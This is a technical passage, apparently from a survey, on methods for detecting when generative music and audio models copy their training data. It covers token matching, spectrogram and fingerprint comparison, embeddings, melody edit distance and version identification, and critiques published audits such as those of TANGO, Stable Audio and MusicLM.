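Comparing tokens position by position works only if the copy is exactly aligned in time with the original. If the true continuation is s₁, …, s₁₂₅ and the model skips the first token, it outputs s₂, …, s₁₂₆. At MusicLM's 25 tokens a second, this is the same music starting 40 milliseconds early, which no listener would notice without hearing the two together.

At position i, the test now compares s_i with s_(i+1). They agree only where the recording has the same token twice in a row. If that occurs at 10 of the 125 positions, the agreement is 8%, and the output fails both the exact test and the 80% rule. The histogram loses one s₁ and gains one s₁₂₆. Because only one of the 125 tokens changes, the transport cost is at most D/125, where D is the distance between those two tokens. The histogram method would almost certainly flag the copy.

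Similarly, if the model copies two seconds perfectly, drops one token and then copies the rest, only about 40% of the positions match, plus a few by chance. Neither test used edit distance, which would handle both cases because it counts the insertions and deletions needed to turn one sequence into the other. The shifted sequence is only two edits from the original, one deletion at the start and one insertion at the end.

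Even a copy in perfect time can fail to match token by token, because a codec can encode the same sound as different tokens. Better codec training can reduce this problem. Liu and colleagues trained a speech codec with a penalty for encoding a short slice differently on its own than in context, and for changing the encoding when the phase changed slightly. Token agreement in the first three layers, measured on 0.2-second slices, rose from about 15% to 91%. Position-by-position tests should miss fewer copies in a model built on such a codec.

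### Monotonous passages

The histogram method tolerates shifts because it ignores order, but ignoring order also creates false matches. A token sequence and its reverse have exactly the same histogram. Two different tunes on the same piano could also have very similar histograms if they use the same notes about equally often.

The problem is worst when a passage has few distinct tokens, such as a held synthesizer chord or a plain drum loop. Entropy measures this variety. If p_i is the share of token i in a passage, then

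H = −Σ_i p_i log₂ p_i.

A passage that uses two tokens equally often has an entropy of 1 bit, and one that uses 24 tokens equally often has about 4.6 bits. Agostinelli and colleagues report an average of 4.6 bits for 125-token samples in general, but only 1.0 bit for approximate matches with a cost below 0.5, the closest by this measure. So the closest matches were mostly passages with very little to copy. The 1.0-bit average doesn't cover matches with costs between 0.5 and 0.85, which may be more varied, so it doesn't justify dismissing the whole 1%.

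Predictable passages also inflate exact-match rates, and the text experiments that MusicLM's test adapts used a second model as a control. GPT-2, an older model trained on a different dataset, completed about 6% of the prompts exactly, compared with 40% for a model of similar size trained on the passages. The passages GPT-2 completed were mostly number sequences, repeated tokens and common phrases. A music test could use the same kind of control by giving the same openings to a generator trained on other recordings, provided that both models use the same tokens. Researchers could also report the entropy of every match, or exclude matches below a minimum entropy.

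### Copies that a low match rate leaves out

A low token-match rate shows that a model, given the opening of a random training recording, seldom continues it with the same tokens in the same places. This is useful evidence against frequent verbatim copying under prompts that should encourage it. It is much weaker evidence that the model rarely copies music, because in a 2026 comparison by Kim and colleagues, both kinds of token test missed nearly all the copies that listeners had confirmed.

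One reason for caution is that random sampling tends to miss heavily repeated recordings. In the text experiments, a model with 2.7 billion parameters completed 53.6% of the sequences that occurred 100 times, but a random sample of 50,000 sequences would contain hardly any repeated that often. A music model could therefore have a very low average memorization rate and still reproduce a few heavily repeated tracks.

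Both music tests also compared each continuation only with the recording that supplied the opening, so an output that moved into a different training track counted as new. In the text experiments, 15.8% of outputs for sequences with 100 repetitions matched the expected continuation, but 32.6% appeared, together with their prompts, somewhere in the training data. Music tests could easily miss matches in the same way, because two tracks may open with the same sample and then diverge. The risk seems particularly high for MusicGen, because about 390,000 of its roughly 400,000 training tracks came from two stock-music collections, which may hold several edits of one piece.

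Searching the whole training set for exact matches would have been practical. MusicGen's 20,000 hours of training music come to about 3.6 billion first-layer tokens, or roughly 7 gigabytes at two bytes each. The text researchers indexed about 800 gigabytes to count repeated passages. Searching for shorter runs, say 50 tokens (one second), would also find shifted copies, since a run can match at any position. But it would also return many loops and silences, and would still miss copies whose tokens differ from the original's.

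## Comparing recordings by spectrogram, fingerprint and embedding

A tester who can't compare tokens can still compare the sound itself, whatever the model's design. Usually, a program reduces every output and training recording to a short description, scores the pairs for similarity and picks out the closest ones. People then listen to those pairs and decide which are copies.

The descriptions have to be short because there are so many pairs of recordings to compare. For TANGO, Bralios and colleagues compared about 45,000 outputs with about 45,000 training clips, about two billion pairs in all. The copies a short description misses depend on what it leaves out. A spectrogram shows when energy occurs and at what frequency, while a fingerprint records only the positions of the strongest points. What an embedding captures depends on what its network learned to tell apart.

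### Scoring a pair of spectrograms

Bralios and colleagues used the same coarse mel spectrograms as in their search for duplicates. With 107 time steps and 16 frequency bands, each 10-second clip becomes 1,712 numbers. They measured each number in decibels relative to the loudest cell and raised anything below −40 to −40. Laid end to end, the numbers form a vector. The similarity between an output q and a training clip r is the cosine of the angle between their vectors:

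s(q, r) = q·r / (‖q‖ ‖r‖).

The cosine is 1 when two vectors point in the same direction. Here it is high even for unrelated clips, because every value lies between −40 and 0, so all the vectors point roughly the same way. If half of a clip's cells are at −40 and half at −20, another clip with the same mix of values in an unrelated arrangement would score about 0.90 against it. A clip of steady hiss, with the same value in every cell, would score 0.95 against either of them, even though it shares no pattern with them. Without a correction, many of the top matches would be hiss, hum or near-silence.

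The correction is the one from the duplicate search, which subtracts part of a clip's average similarity to background clips:

ŝ(q, r) = s(q, r) − β · (1/K) Σ_k s(q, b_k),

where b₁ to b_K are the K background clips most similar to q, with K = 5 and β = 0.5 as before. Bralios and colleagues flagged an output if its best corrected score was at least 0.5005. This sets a higher bar for sounds that resemble everything. An output with a background average of 0.98 needs a raw similarity of 0.9905 to pass, while one with an average of 0.92 needs only 0.9605. An exact copy has a raw similarity of 1 and passes in almost every case.

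This method compares the two spectrograms cell by cell, so it works only if they line up. Each time step is 96 milliseconds, so a copy that starts half a second late is shifted by about five columns. Such shifts may not matter much for a model that learned from whole 10-second clips and generates clips of the same length. For songs, a tester would have to cut every recording into overlapping windows and compare them all. A change of key also shifts the pattern along the frequency axis, though with only 16 bands a small change may have little effect.

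### TANGO with small and large training sets

To check that their method could find copies, Bralios and colleagues trained two extra versions of TANGO on small subsets of AudioCaps, one with 1,000 clips and the other with 5,000, where memorization was very likely. They generated one output for each of a model's training captions, then searched the training clips for matches, once using spectrograms and once using 512-dimensional CLAP embeddings.

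With 1,000 training clips, over 90% of the outputs were almost identical to a training clip. The threshold of 0.5005 comes from this model's scores.

With 5,000 clips, the same spectrogram threshold flagged 178 outputs. Bralios and colleagues set the CLAP threshold to flag 178 as well, then inspected every pair. They confirmed 31 copies on the spectrogram list and 28 on the CLAP list, with only 2 on both. The total was 57 different copies, or 1.1% of the outputs. Some were not exact but contained a nearly identical pattern, such as the same sounds at the same moments.

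For the model trained on all 45,000 clips, each method flagged 2,278 outputs. Only about a dozen on each list may have met the definition of a copy, with slightly more on the spectrogram list. So around 99.5% of the flagged pairs were false alarms, and listening to both clips in every pair on one list would take about 13 hours.

The paper's conclusion reports roughly 5 to 10 verified copies per 10,000 training samples, which would be 23 to 45 copies for 45,000 samples. The two lists have a dozen copies each, which is 2.7 per 10,000 if the lists are identical and 5.3 if they have no copies in common. The counts therefore fit only the bottom of the stated range, and 3 to 5 per 10,000 is a safer figure to cite. It is still a minimum, because neither search would have found every copy.

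The fall from over 90% to about 0.05% is good evidence that a small training set leads to copying, but it doesn't separate the effect of having fewer clips from the effect of repeating each clip more often. Both small models trained for 62,200 steps, no more than the original model. If the batches were the same size, each of the 1,000 clips came up about 45 times as often in training as a clip in the full set, which could explain much of the copying.

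### Whether spectrograms detect copies better than CLAP

Bralios and colleagues conclude that spectrograms are more robust than learned embeddings for finding copies, and Modrzejewski and colleagues repeat this in their 2026 tutorial. Results from the 1,000-clip model support this conclusion, since spectrogram scores separated its outputs from ordinary training clips more cleanly than CLAP scores did. But nearly all of those outputs were almost exact copies, which are the easiest to find.

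The 5,000-clip model gives much weaker support. Excluding the two copies that both methods found, the spectrogram search found 29 and CLAP found 26, a gap that chance could easily produce. The small overlap matters more. The spectrogram search found only 2 of the 28 copies on the CLAP list, and CLAP found only 2 of the 31 on the spectrogram list. Each method missed over 90% of the copies the other found, so neither is robust in any ordinary sense.

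The small overlap also suggests that there were more copies to find. If the two methods missed copies independently, finding 31 and 28 copies with 2 in common would imply about 31 × 28 / 2 = 434 copies among the 5,000 outputs. That estimate is probably too high, because the methods respond to different kinds of resemblance and so tend to find different copies. It is also very uncertain, because the overlap is only two. Still, the 57 copies found could be well short of the true number.

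CLAP and the spectrogram search returned different training clips for some of the full model's outputs. For an output with sneezes, CLAP returned a clip with a sneeze at the same moment as the output's first sneeze. The spectrogram search returned a clip with a burp at that moment, because the two sounds have similar energy. For an output with snoring, the spectrogram search found a very close match, while CLAP found a clip that also had snoring but matched less well. Testers should therefore run both searches if they can, and listen to both lists of results.

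### How an audio fingerprint works

Audio fingerprinting is older than generative models. Its purpose is to identify a recording from a short and often noisy excerpt, such as a song playing in a bar. Wang, in *An Industrial-Strength Audio Search Algorithm*, describes the method behind the music-recognition service Shazam:

1. Compute the spectrogram and keep only its peaks, the points with more energy than everything around them. Ignore how loud they are, so that each peak is just a time and a frequency.
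2. Take each peak as an anchor and pair it with several others in a set zone near it.
3. Turn each pair into a short code, called a hash, made of the two frequencies and the time between them. Store the hash with the name of the track and the anchor's time in it.
4. Compute the hashes of the unknown excerpt and look them up. For each match, subtract the anchor's time in the excerpt from its time in the track.

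If the excerpt comes from the track, most of the true hash matches have the same time difference between track and excerpt. For example, an excerpt might have a peak at 800 Hz after 1.0 second and another at 1,200 Hz after 1.3 seconds, which gives the hash (800, 1200, 0.3). If the same hash occurs 61.0 seconds into a song, the time difference is 60.0 seconds. One such match could be a coincidence, but if 40 other hashes from the excerpt also give 60.0, the excerpt almost certainly starts one minute into that song. The score is the number of hashes with the same time difference.

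Wang estimates that pairing each anchor peak with ten others makes the search about 10,000 times faster, though the database needs ten times the storage. A single peak's frequency takes only about 10 bits, so it matches peaks in nearly every song. A pair takes 30 bits and is about a million times more specific.

The cost is that both peaks have to survive whatever happened to the recording. If each peak survives with probability p, a given pair survives with probability p². But an anchor with F partners needs only one of them, so the chance that at least one of its hashes survives is

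p · [1 − (1 − p)^F].

For p = 0.3 and F = 10, each hash has a 9% chance of surviving, but an anchor has a 29% chance of keeping at least one hash. This makes the method resistant to noise. Wang reports that the system can identify a badly corrupted 15-second excerpt from only 1–2% of its hashes. In a test with 10,000 tracks, it recognised half of the 15-second excerpts even when pub noise had about eight times the energy of the music.

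Fingerprinting can also identify several tracks playing at once. This could be useful in a memorization test, because a model might put a copied guitar part under new drums. The copied part's strongest spectrogram peaks would remain in the mixture, whereas an embedding of the whole clip would blend the guitar and drums.

Neural fingerprints replace the hand-designed peaks with a trained network. *Contrastive and Transfer Learning for Effective Audio Fingerprinting* (2025) describes the usual training method. A program alters each clip x, for example by adding noise, to make a second version M(x), and the network f turns both into vectors. Training pulls f(x) and f(M(x)) together and pushes the vectors of different songs apart. A common form of the training loss, for clip i and its altered version j, is

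ℓ(i, j) = −log [ exp(s_ij / τ) / Σ_(k≠i) exp(s_ik / τ) ],

where s is cosine similarity, k runs over the other clips in the batch, and τ controls how heavily the closest wrong answers count. The loss is small only when j is much closer to i than any other clip is. The network therefore learns to ignore exactly those changes that M makes. *Robust Neural Audio Fingerprinting using Music Foundation Models* (2025) starts from large networks already trained on music and uses a broader set of alterations.

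### Re-rendered copies and fingerprints

Both kinds of fingerprint should work well when a model reproduces a training recording almost exactly. A vocoder that changes only the phase leaves the spectrogram's peaks in place, and a neural codec's compression resembles the phone compression that Shazam had to handle.

A copy that the model performs anew is much harder to detect by fingerprint. If the chorus is three semitones higher, every frequency rises by 19% and no hash stays the same. If it keeps its pitch but is 2% faster, many hashes may still match, but the time difference between the copy and the original drifts by 0.3 seconds over 15 seconds of music. A new singer changes the timing and overtones of every note. Wang writes that the method isn't expected to generalize to live recordings, and suspected lip-synching when it did match a concert to a studio recording. Wang also writes that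 the method can distinguish performances by the same artist that sound identical to people.

Neural fingerprints tolerate more alteration of a recording, but only of the kinds they were trained to handle. In *Unified Music Identification for Tracks and Versions*, Araz, Serrà and colleagues (2026) tested several models on real recordings by taking a 10-second excerpt from each of about 116,000 tracks and checking how often each model ranked the right track first. For some queries, they changed the pitch by up to an octave or the speed by up to a factor of two, and for others they also added room echo, background noise and the effects of a loudspeaker and microphone. They also tested whether each model could use a whole track to find other versions of the same song.

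| Model | Clean excerpt | Altered | Altered and degraded | Other versions (1 is perfect) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NMFP, a neural fingerprint | 97.4% | 48.8% | 47.2% | 0.010 |
| GraFPrint, a neural fingerprint | 71.0% | 36.3% | 12.0% | 0.014 |
| CLAP, a general embedding | 84.5% | 32.1% | 1.9% | 0.019 |

The 48.8% for NMFP exaggerates its ability to recognise shifted or stretched excerpts, because a quarter of the excerpts in the altered set, chosen at random, kept their original pitch and speed. If NMFP recognised nearly all of those, it recognised only about a third of the excerpts that were shifted or stretched. It handled noise well because its training included noise. None of the three models could find other versions of a song. That task requires a network trained for version identification.

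These recordings were all made by people, and there is very little evidence on generated audio. Barnett and colleagues dismiss traditional fingerprints for detecting copies in it, arguing that generative models don't usually reproduce the low-level detail that fingerprints depend on. But Batlle-Roca, Liao and colleagues, in *Towards Assessing Data Replication in Music Generation with Music Similarity Metrics*, suggest that fingerprints might detect exact copies of fragments. Neither group tests its claim, and they may disagree because they have different kinds of copy in mind. Kim and colleagues compared six detectors in 2026, but none was a fingerprint, so the comparison doesn't help settle the question.

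A fingerprint search is worth running because a strong match is strong evidence of copying. Dozens of hashes that agree on one time difference are very unlikely to arise by chance, and they show which part of the training recording the output repeats. When Shazam users reported false matches, Wang often found that the song did sample the other recording or plagiarize it. Finding no match is much weaker evidence that nothing was copied, because it does little to rule out re-performed copies.

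### The Stable Audio audits

Embeddings have been the most popular choice for audits of new music models, partly because anyone can download a network such as CLAP and apply it to any recording. Searching is also quick. Araz and colleagues divided the stored vectors into clusters and, for short excerpts, compared each query only with the vectors in the nearest 1% of clusters. This can occasionally miss the best match, but it makes searching millions of clips practical.

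The two Stable Audio audits both relied on CLAP, and neither found copies. For Stable Audio 2, Evans and colleagues used CLAP to rank the outputs for the 5,566 repeated recordings and the 586 outside captions by their closeness to the training data. They then listened to the top 50 alongside their closest matches and judged none to be a copy. They also checked some outputs they thought especially good and found no copies there either.

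*Stable Audio Open* reports the same procedure. Its developers listened to the 50 outputs closest to the training set, both for the repeated recordings and for the random training prompts. The nearest matches included simple sounds, such as a storm or a 1,000 Hz tone, which resemble each other whether or not the model has memorized anything.

These results make frequent, near-exact copying unlikely, but the tests could easily have missed rarer or less exact copies. In each test, the listeners heard at most about 1% of the outputs, selected using CLAP. In the full TANGO test, about a dozen of the 2,278 outputs flagged by CLAP were copies. A random sample of 50 from those flagged outputs would have had only about a one-in-four chance of containing a copy. Copies probably rank higher than average, so the top 50 should be more likely to include one, but they could still leave out most of the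 copies.

CLAP's training adds to the problem. The model learned to place sounds near matching descriptions, so two recordings that fit the same description should end up close together, whoever made them. In the MixAudio audit, Kim and colleagues found that at least 96% of the outputs CLAP flagged were unrelated to their closest match, and that CLAP detected only 1 of the 32 confirmed copies. They attribute this to timbre, which dominated the scores. Araz and colleagues also warn against using CLAP to measure musical similarity, since it can't recognise two versions of the same song.

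The Stable Audio Open result also does not hold for the model in general, since *Mitigating data replication in text-to-audio generative diffusion models through anti-memorization guidance* (2025) later found copies in the model's output. The original audit is best read as finding no exact copies among a small number of outputs that CLAP ranked highest.

### Comparing embeddings with listeners

Barnett and colleagues tested whether embedding scores agree with human hearing. They used VampNet, an open model that generates variations on a short piece of music, and cut songs from its training data into 5 million three-second clips. They compared CLAP with CLMR, a network trained only on music.

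For each of 1,000 random clips, researchers ranked the 10,000 most similar clips and formed groups at different levels of similarity. The most similar group lay two standard deviations above the median similarity of those 10,000, and the least similar group represented random pairs.

| Group | CLAP similarity | CLMR similarity |
|---|---|---|
| Two standard deviations above the median | 0.955 | 0.875 |
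| One standard deviation above | 0.885 | 0.784 |
| Median of the closest 10,000 | 0.815 | 0.693 |
| Random pair | 0.513 | 0.151 |

For each embedding, 150 online listeners then heard a target clip and two others from different groups, and chose the one that sounded more like the target. When one clip came from the highest group, listeners chose it 97.4% of the time for CLAP and 93.2% for CLMR.

This shows that the scores order clips sensibly, at least for large differences, but it doesn't test copy detection, because nobody asked the listeners whether two clips were the same piece of music. Two upbeat piano loops can sound far more alike than a piano loop and a random rock song without either loop being a copy.

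Barnett and colleagues also altered clips and checked whether the embeddings could still find the originals among the 5 million. CLMR and CLAP usually found them after a pitch change of up to three semitones or a speed change of up to 5%. Both did much worse when the speed changed by more than 10%, and they failed when background noise was added unless it was barely audible. In another test, each clip combined part of the original with part of a different song. CLMR found the original consistently only when it made up at least 50–60% of the clip, while CLAP needed over 80%, or about two and a half seconds of a three-second clip.

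Finally, they generated 10,000 outputs from 1,000 prompts and searched for the training clip closest to each one. By CLMR similarity, 32% of the outputs had a match at or above 0.875, the level of the highest group in the listening test, and 0.9% had one at or above 0.955. The 32% is not a copying rate, because real training clips also closely resemble one another. Even their fifth-closest matches had an average CLMR similarity of 0.872, though some of those matches may have come from the same song. The outputs were less similar to the training clips by this measure, with their closest matches averaging 0.846.

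The two embeddings also disagreed about the most extreme cases. The highest CLMR similarity between an output and a training clip was 0.999, which looks like a near-perfect copy, but the highest CLAP similarity for any output was 0.960. An exact copy should score close to 1 on both, so at least one score is misleading for the output that scored 0.999, and someone would have to listen to it to find out which.

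Shrinking the training set made little difference for VampNet, unlike for TANGO. Barnett and colleagues retrained VampNet on 30,550 songs instead of 795,000, and the average similarity to the closest clip rose only from 0.846 to 0.850 by CLMR and from 0.795 to 0.804 by CLAP. But 30,550 songs is still far more audio than 1,000 ten-second clips, so the smaller training set may still have been too large for copying to become common. The average would also barely change if a few new copies appeared among thousands of ordinary outputs.

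### MiRA and its controlled test

A tester can combine several measures if no single one finds every kind of copy. Batlle-Roca and colleagues developed MiRA, an open tool that compares generated music with training music on four measures. They chose the four by testing five candidates on audio known to contain copies.

They used 30-second song previews in six genres, from techno to bolero. In each genre, 400 reference songs stood in for training data and 400 other songs stood in for a model's output. They pasted a piece of a reference song into one of the other songs at a random point. The piece filled 5, 10, 15, 25 or 50% of the preview (1.5 to 15 seconds). They made ten versions for each reference song at each length, which gave 120,000 altered previews. As a baseline, they compared the reference songs in each genre with one another.

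| Measure | What it compares | Result |
|---|---|---|
| CoverID | Melody and harmony | Detected copying from 5% in three genres and from 10% in the others |
| KL divergence | The tags that a sound classifier assigns | Differed from the baseline at 5%, but barely changed with longer copies |
| CLAP | General-purpose embeddings | Detected copying from 5%, with higher scores for longer copies |
| DEfNet | Embeddings trained for music similarity | Detected copying from 5%, with higher scores for longer copies |
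| FAD | Distributions of CLAP embeddings | Rated songs without copies as more similar |

Batlle-Roca and colleagues rejected the last measure and kept the other four. KL divergence was a doubtful choice because, in the dub genre, it rated unrelated songs as more similar on average than songs with copied pieces.

CLAP could detect a copy that filled 5% of a clip in MiRA's test but needed over 80% in Barnett and colleagues' test, because the two tests defined detection differently. MiRA's test compared thousands of pairs with copying against up to 160,000 pairs without it, and with so many pairs even a tiny difference in average scores is statistically significant. That doesn't mean that anyone could pick out one copied song by its score. Barnett and colleagues tested whether the right clip ranked first among 5 million, which is harder and much closer to what an audit has to do. MiRA's figures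 of 5% and 10% therefore don't show the shortest copy that the tool will reliably catch.

The pasted pieces were also exact copies, without pitch changes, added echo or a vocoder. Batlle-Roca and colleagues acknowledge this and that they did not test generated music. They leave the choice of threshold to the user and recommend a control group of similar songs that were not in the model's training data.

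*On the Human and Computer Alignment of Attribute-Based Music Matches* (Batlle-Roca, Choi and colleagues, 2026) later compared the four measures with the judgments of 83 people with musical expertise. In each trial, listeners heard a reference excerpt and two others, and chose which of the two better matched it in melody, harmony, rhythm, voice and timbre, or chose neither. The 300 trials drew on known cases of plagiarism, cover versions and AI-generated music.

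For music made by people, CoverID agreed best with listeners on melody and harmony, while CLAP and DEfNet agreed best on rhythm, voice and timbre. KL divergence agreed moderately on rhythm, voice and timbre but failed on melody and harmony. A high CLAP score with a low CoverID score may therefore mean that two recordings sound similar but have different tunes, so a tester learns more from the four separate scores than from their average.

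The generated music was much less informative. For 120 trials, Stable Audio Open generated excerpts that resembled a reference track to different degrees. These had so many flaws that listeners mostly chose neither and hardly agreed with one another, and the measures predicted their choices little better than chance. The other 30 trials used published examples of AI songs suspected of plagiarism. For these, the measures followed much the same pattern as for human music, but with more uncertainty because the cases were so few. Someone had also already noticed these cases, so they can't show how many copies the measures would find in a large batch of ordinary outputs.

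## Comparing melodies and versions of a song

Spectrograms, fingerprints and general embeddings can all miss a copied song if the model generates it with different instruments, in another key or at another speed. To find such a copy, a tester has to compare the compositions. The tester can transcribe both songs and compare their melodies, or use a network trained to recognise different performances of the same song directly from the audio.

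### Comparing two melodies note by note

A melody comparison on audio starts with a transcription, which lists the pitch, start and length of each note. A program can then find the edit distance between two melodies a and b step by step, counting a substituted note as one edit, just like an insertion or deletion. If D(i, j) is the distance between the first i notes of a and the first j notes of b, then

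D(i, j) = min[ D(i−1, j) + 1, D(i, j−1) + 1, D(i−1, j−1) + c ],

where c is 0 if note i of a equals note j of b, and 1 otherwise. Dividing the final distance by the length of the original and subtracting the result from 1 gives a similarity score.

Suppose the original melody is C D E G E D C and the suspected copy is D E F♯ A G E D. Three ways of writing the same pair give three scores:

| Representation | Original | Suspected copy | Edits | Similarity |
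|---|---|---|---|---|
| Notes as played | C D E G E D C | D E F♯ A G E D | 4 of 7 | 0.43 |
| Notes after aligning the keys | C D E G E D C | C D E G F D C | 1 of 7 | 0.86 |
| Intervals in semitones | +2 +2 +3 −3 −2 −2 | +2 +2 +3 −2 −3 −2 | 2 of 6 | 0.67 |

Without key alignment, the score is low, and even the notes that match don't correspond to each other in the two melodies. After the copy is moved down a whole tone, only its fifth note differs. Comparing intervals makes key alignment unnecessary, but one changed note alters the intervals before and after it. A threshold of 0.8 would therefore flag this pair when comparing aligned notes but not when comparing intervals.

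Comparing intervals works better than comparing notes when a copy changes key partway through. If the copy were C D E G F♯ E D, with the last three notes a whole tone too high, the aligned notes would score 0.71 and the intervals 0.83. Because the scores differ, a threshold is valid only for the representation the tester used to set it.

A program can align the keys by trying all 12 transpositions and keeping the best score. This also gives unrelated melodies 12 chances to match, so the tester has to score the controls the same way. The program can remove tempo differences by measuring note lengths in beats instead of seconds, but it may detect the beat at half its true speed. Ignoring note lengths avoids that problem but discards the rhythm.

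*SSIMuse* (Ji, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes a method that searches over key and tempo and can handle chords. It represents each piece as a piano roll, a grid of time and pitch in which a cell is filled while its note sounds. The method ignores which octave a note is in, then tries different starting points, 12 key shifts and 17 tempo ratios between 1/16 and 16. For each combination, it divides the number of filled cells the two grids share by the number filled in either, with a penalty for large changes in timing. Without the search over tempo ratios, its scores responded much less to copies at a different speed.

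### PhraseVAE's nearest-melody test

*PhraseVAE and PhraseLDM* (Ou and Wang, 2025) used edit distance to test a system that generates whole songs as notes, so nothing had to be transcribed. PhraseVAE compresses each instrument's part in each bar into a short list of numbers, and PhraseLDM generates the lists for a whole song by diffusion.

One method extracts the melody of each generated song as a string of symbols and compares it with every melody in the training set. The similarity score is one minus the word error rate, a measure from speech recognition that divides the edit distance by the length of the reference string. The highest score measures how close the song comes to its nearest training melody.

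A high score may just mean that the tune is common, so Ou and Wang also compare the two nearest training melodies. If d₁ is the distance to the nearest and d₂ the distance to the second nearest, they count the output as memorized when

d₁ / d₂ < 1/3.

Suppose the nearest melody is at a distance of 0.10. If the next is at 0.80, the ratio is 0.125 and the test flags the output. If the next is at 0.15, the ratio is 0.67 and it doesn't. A tune that many songwriters use should have several close neighbours in the training set, while a copy of one distinctive song should have only one.

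This safeguard fails if the training set contains two versions of the copied song. Both will be close to the output, so the ratio will be near 1 and the test will miss the copy. Since repetition makes memorization more likely, these are some of the copies a tester most needs to find. Grouping versions of the same song first and taking d₂ from a different group would fix this. The test also compares whole melodies, so it would miss an eight-bar chorus copied into an otherwise new song.

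Ou and Wang trained the models on about 800 pop songs and generated 20 songs from each version. With 64 numbers per phrase, the test flagged none. With 128, it flagged 4 after 140,000 training steps and 10 or 11 after 170,000 (the paper gives both 50% and 55%). By then, the 128-number version also scored better than the 64-number one on phrase quality and on the repetition of sections, so someone choosing a model on those measures would have picked the one that copied.

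Finding no copies among 20 songs is compatible with a true copying rate of up to about 14%. The test flagged one of 20 real songs from the training set, perhaps because the set contains another version of it.

### Allowing for ordinary borrowing

Human composers borrow from one another too, so a similarity score needs a baseline from human music. Yin, Reuben and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring When a Music Generation Algorithm Copies Too Much*, define the originality of a passage q, relative to a collection R, as

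originality(q, R) = 1 − max similarity(q, r), over all passages r in R.

An exact copy gets an originality score of 0. The study first scored random passages from human pieces against the rest of the same collection to measure how much borrowing was normal. It then moved a window through generated pieces and plotted their originality over time. The output of Music Transformer, a Google model that generates notes, scored below the 95% confidence interval of the human baseline. With more training, the model began to copy excerpts from its training pieces.

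Many earlier measures relied on exact matches between runs of notes. *A Comprehensive Survey on Deep Music Generation* (2020) describes studies that found the longest sequence in each output that also appeared in the training data, or the share of its short sequences that did. An added ornament can split one long match into two short ones, even though listeners still recognise the tune. Yin and colleagues therefore also represent notes as points in time and pitch and count how many coincide, so an extra note doesn't affect the other matches. Small, irregular timing differences can bring this count close to zero, so they use a fingerprint of the notes instead for expressive performances.

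*MIDI-GPT* (2025) instead counts the cells that differ between two piano rolls and divides by the total number of cells. Most cells are empty, so this distance is small even for unrelated music. A melody fills one of the 128 pitch rows at a time, so two completely different melodies differ in less than 2% of the cells. SSIMuse avoids this problem by ignoring cells that are empty in both piano rolls.

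Short passages match by chance more often than long ones. *Whole-Song Hierarchical Generation of Symbolic Music Using Cascaded Diffusion Models* (2024) compares two-bar melody segments with the whole training set, transposed into all 12 keys. The similarity of two segments is

2 × (notes with the same pitch class and start in both) / (total notes in the two segments),

where the pitch class is the note's name without its octave. Segments from human songs outside the training set had an average best match of 0.66. A program that deliberately copied each bar from a different place in the training set averaged only 0.71, partly because its two-bar segments joined bars that didn't belong together. The model under test averaged 0.65, and the paper concludes that its risk of copying is very low. But if one segment in fifty were an exact copy, the average would rise by only about 0.007, so it says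 little about occasional copying.

### Models for detecting plagiarism

Detecting plagiarism is much the same task, and developers can test their detectors on real disputes. Most detectors focus on melody. *MelodySim* (Lu, Geist and colleagues, 2025) cites a review of 17 lawsuits in which melody counted most, usually together with another element such as rhythm. There is still no agreed standard. *Understanding Human Perception of Music Plagiarism Through a Computational Approach* (2026) aims to derive weights for melody, rhythm and chords from listeners' judgments.

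BMM-Det, the detector from *Fine-Grained Music Plagiarism Detection* (2021), pairs up parts of two melodies so that the total similarity is as high as possible. Its developers also built a dataset of 2,000 pieces with four kinds of imitation, including transposition and changes to note lengths. Ji and colleagues compared BMM-Det with SSIMuse, CLAP and MERT, a general-purpose network trained on music. Given a song from a real plagiarism case, each method had to rank the right original first:

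| Method | 29 songs, 29 possible originals | 18 songs, 39 possible originals |
|---|---|---|
| BMM-Det | 24 | 8 |
| SSIMuse | 23 | 9 |
| MERT | 16 | 9 |
| CLAP | 12 | 5 |

The 18 songs came from cases in which a court had found infringement, yet no method identified more than half of the originals. The search covered only 39 songs, whereas a memorization audit would have to search thousands. CLAP did worst even though every melody was played with the same piano sound, which removed the differences in timbre that usually interfere with its comparisons.

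MelodySim works directly on audio. To train it, Lu and colleagues took 1,568 songs stored as notes and made three variations of each. They kept the melody nearly the same but replaced instruments, removed some of the other parts, broke up chords and changed the key and tempo. The network learned to place ten-second segments with the same melody closer together than segments from different songs. Two songs count as a match if more than 20% of the segments in each resemble segments in the other.

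MelodySim was 97% accurate on its own test set, but one in seven of the matching pairs were a recording paired with itself, which are easy to match. The model also wrongly matched about 6% of the unrelated pairs. At that rate, comparing one output with 10,000 unrelated training songs would produce about 600 false matches.

MelodySim may also rely on more than the melody. Twelve listeners rated the similarity of matching pairs 4.5 out of 7 for melody, but also 3.9 for other aspects, compared with 2.3 for those aspects in unrelated pairs. Lu and colleagues noticed that the model often matched nearly all the segments of two variations, although only the repeated passages should have matched, and they suspect that it also responds to texture.

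### How a network learns to recognise versions

Version identification needs no transcription. Its training data are groups of recordings that people have labelled as the same song, such as an original and its covers. Serrà, Araz and colleagues (2025), in *Supervised Contrastive Learning from Weakly-Labeled Audio Segments for Musical Version Matching*, trained CLEWS by repeating these steps:

1. Choose 25 recordings and add three other versions of each, which makes 100 recordings.
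2. Cut eight 20-second segments from each recording and compute a spectrogram whose rows are evenly spaced in musical pitch. A change of key then moves the whole pattern up or down.
3. Randomly stretch some segments in time, shift their pitch or blank out parts of the spectrogram.
4. Turn each segment into an embedding of 1,024 numbers and measure the distances between segments.
5. Reduce these to one distance d for each pair of recordings. For two versions of a song, average the five closest pairs of segments, using each segment only once. For two different songs, take the single closest pair.
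6. Adjust the network to bring versions closer together and move different songs apart.

The last step minimizes

L = mean of d² over versions + log( ε + mean of exp(−γd²) over different songs ),

with γ = 5 and ε = 10⁻⁶. The first term is large when versions are far apart, and the second when different songs are close together.

If one version is a slow piano ballad in C and another is a fast rock song in E, the network still has to give them similar embeddings, so it can't rely on timbre, tempo or key. It also has to separate the ballad from other songs in the batch, which may include other piano ballads in C. The most reliable clues are what the versions have in common, mainly melody and harmony. Because the labels cover whole songs, training uses only the closest segments; otherwise, it would also pull the verse of one version towards the chorus of another.

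CLEWS scored 0.876 on a standard collection of song versions, where 1 means ranking every version of a song above all other songs. It did much worse with five-second excerpts, and Serrà and colleagues report that even people sometimes can't tell whether two excerpts that short come from the same song, so CLEWS is better suited to finding a copied verse or chorus than a brief hook.

### The YuE audit

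ByteCover2, an earlier model for identifying versions of a song, produces one embedding for a whole song. Its developers reported a score of 0.863 on the same collection, while a reimplementation by Serrà and colleagues reached 0.813. In *YuE*, Yuan, Lin and colleagues (2025) used ByteCover2 to check whether their open song generator copies its training data.

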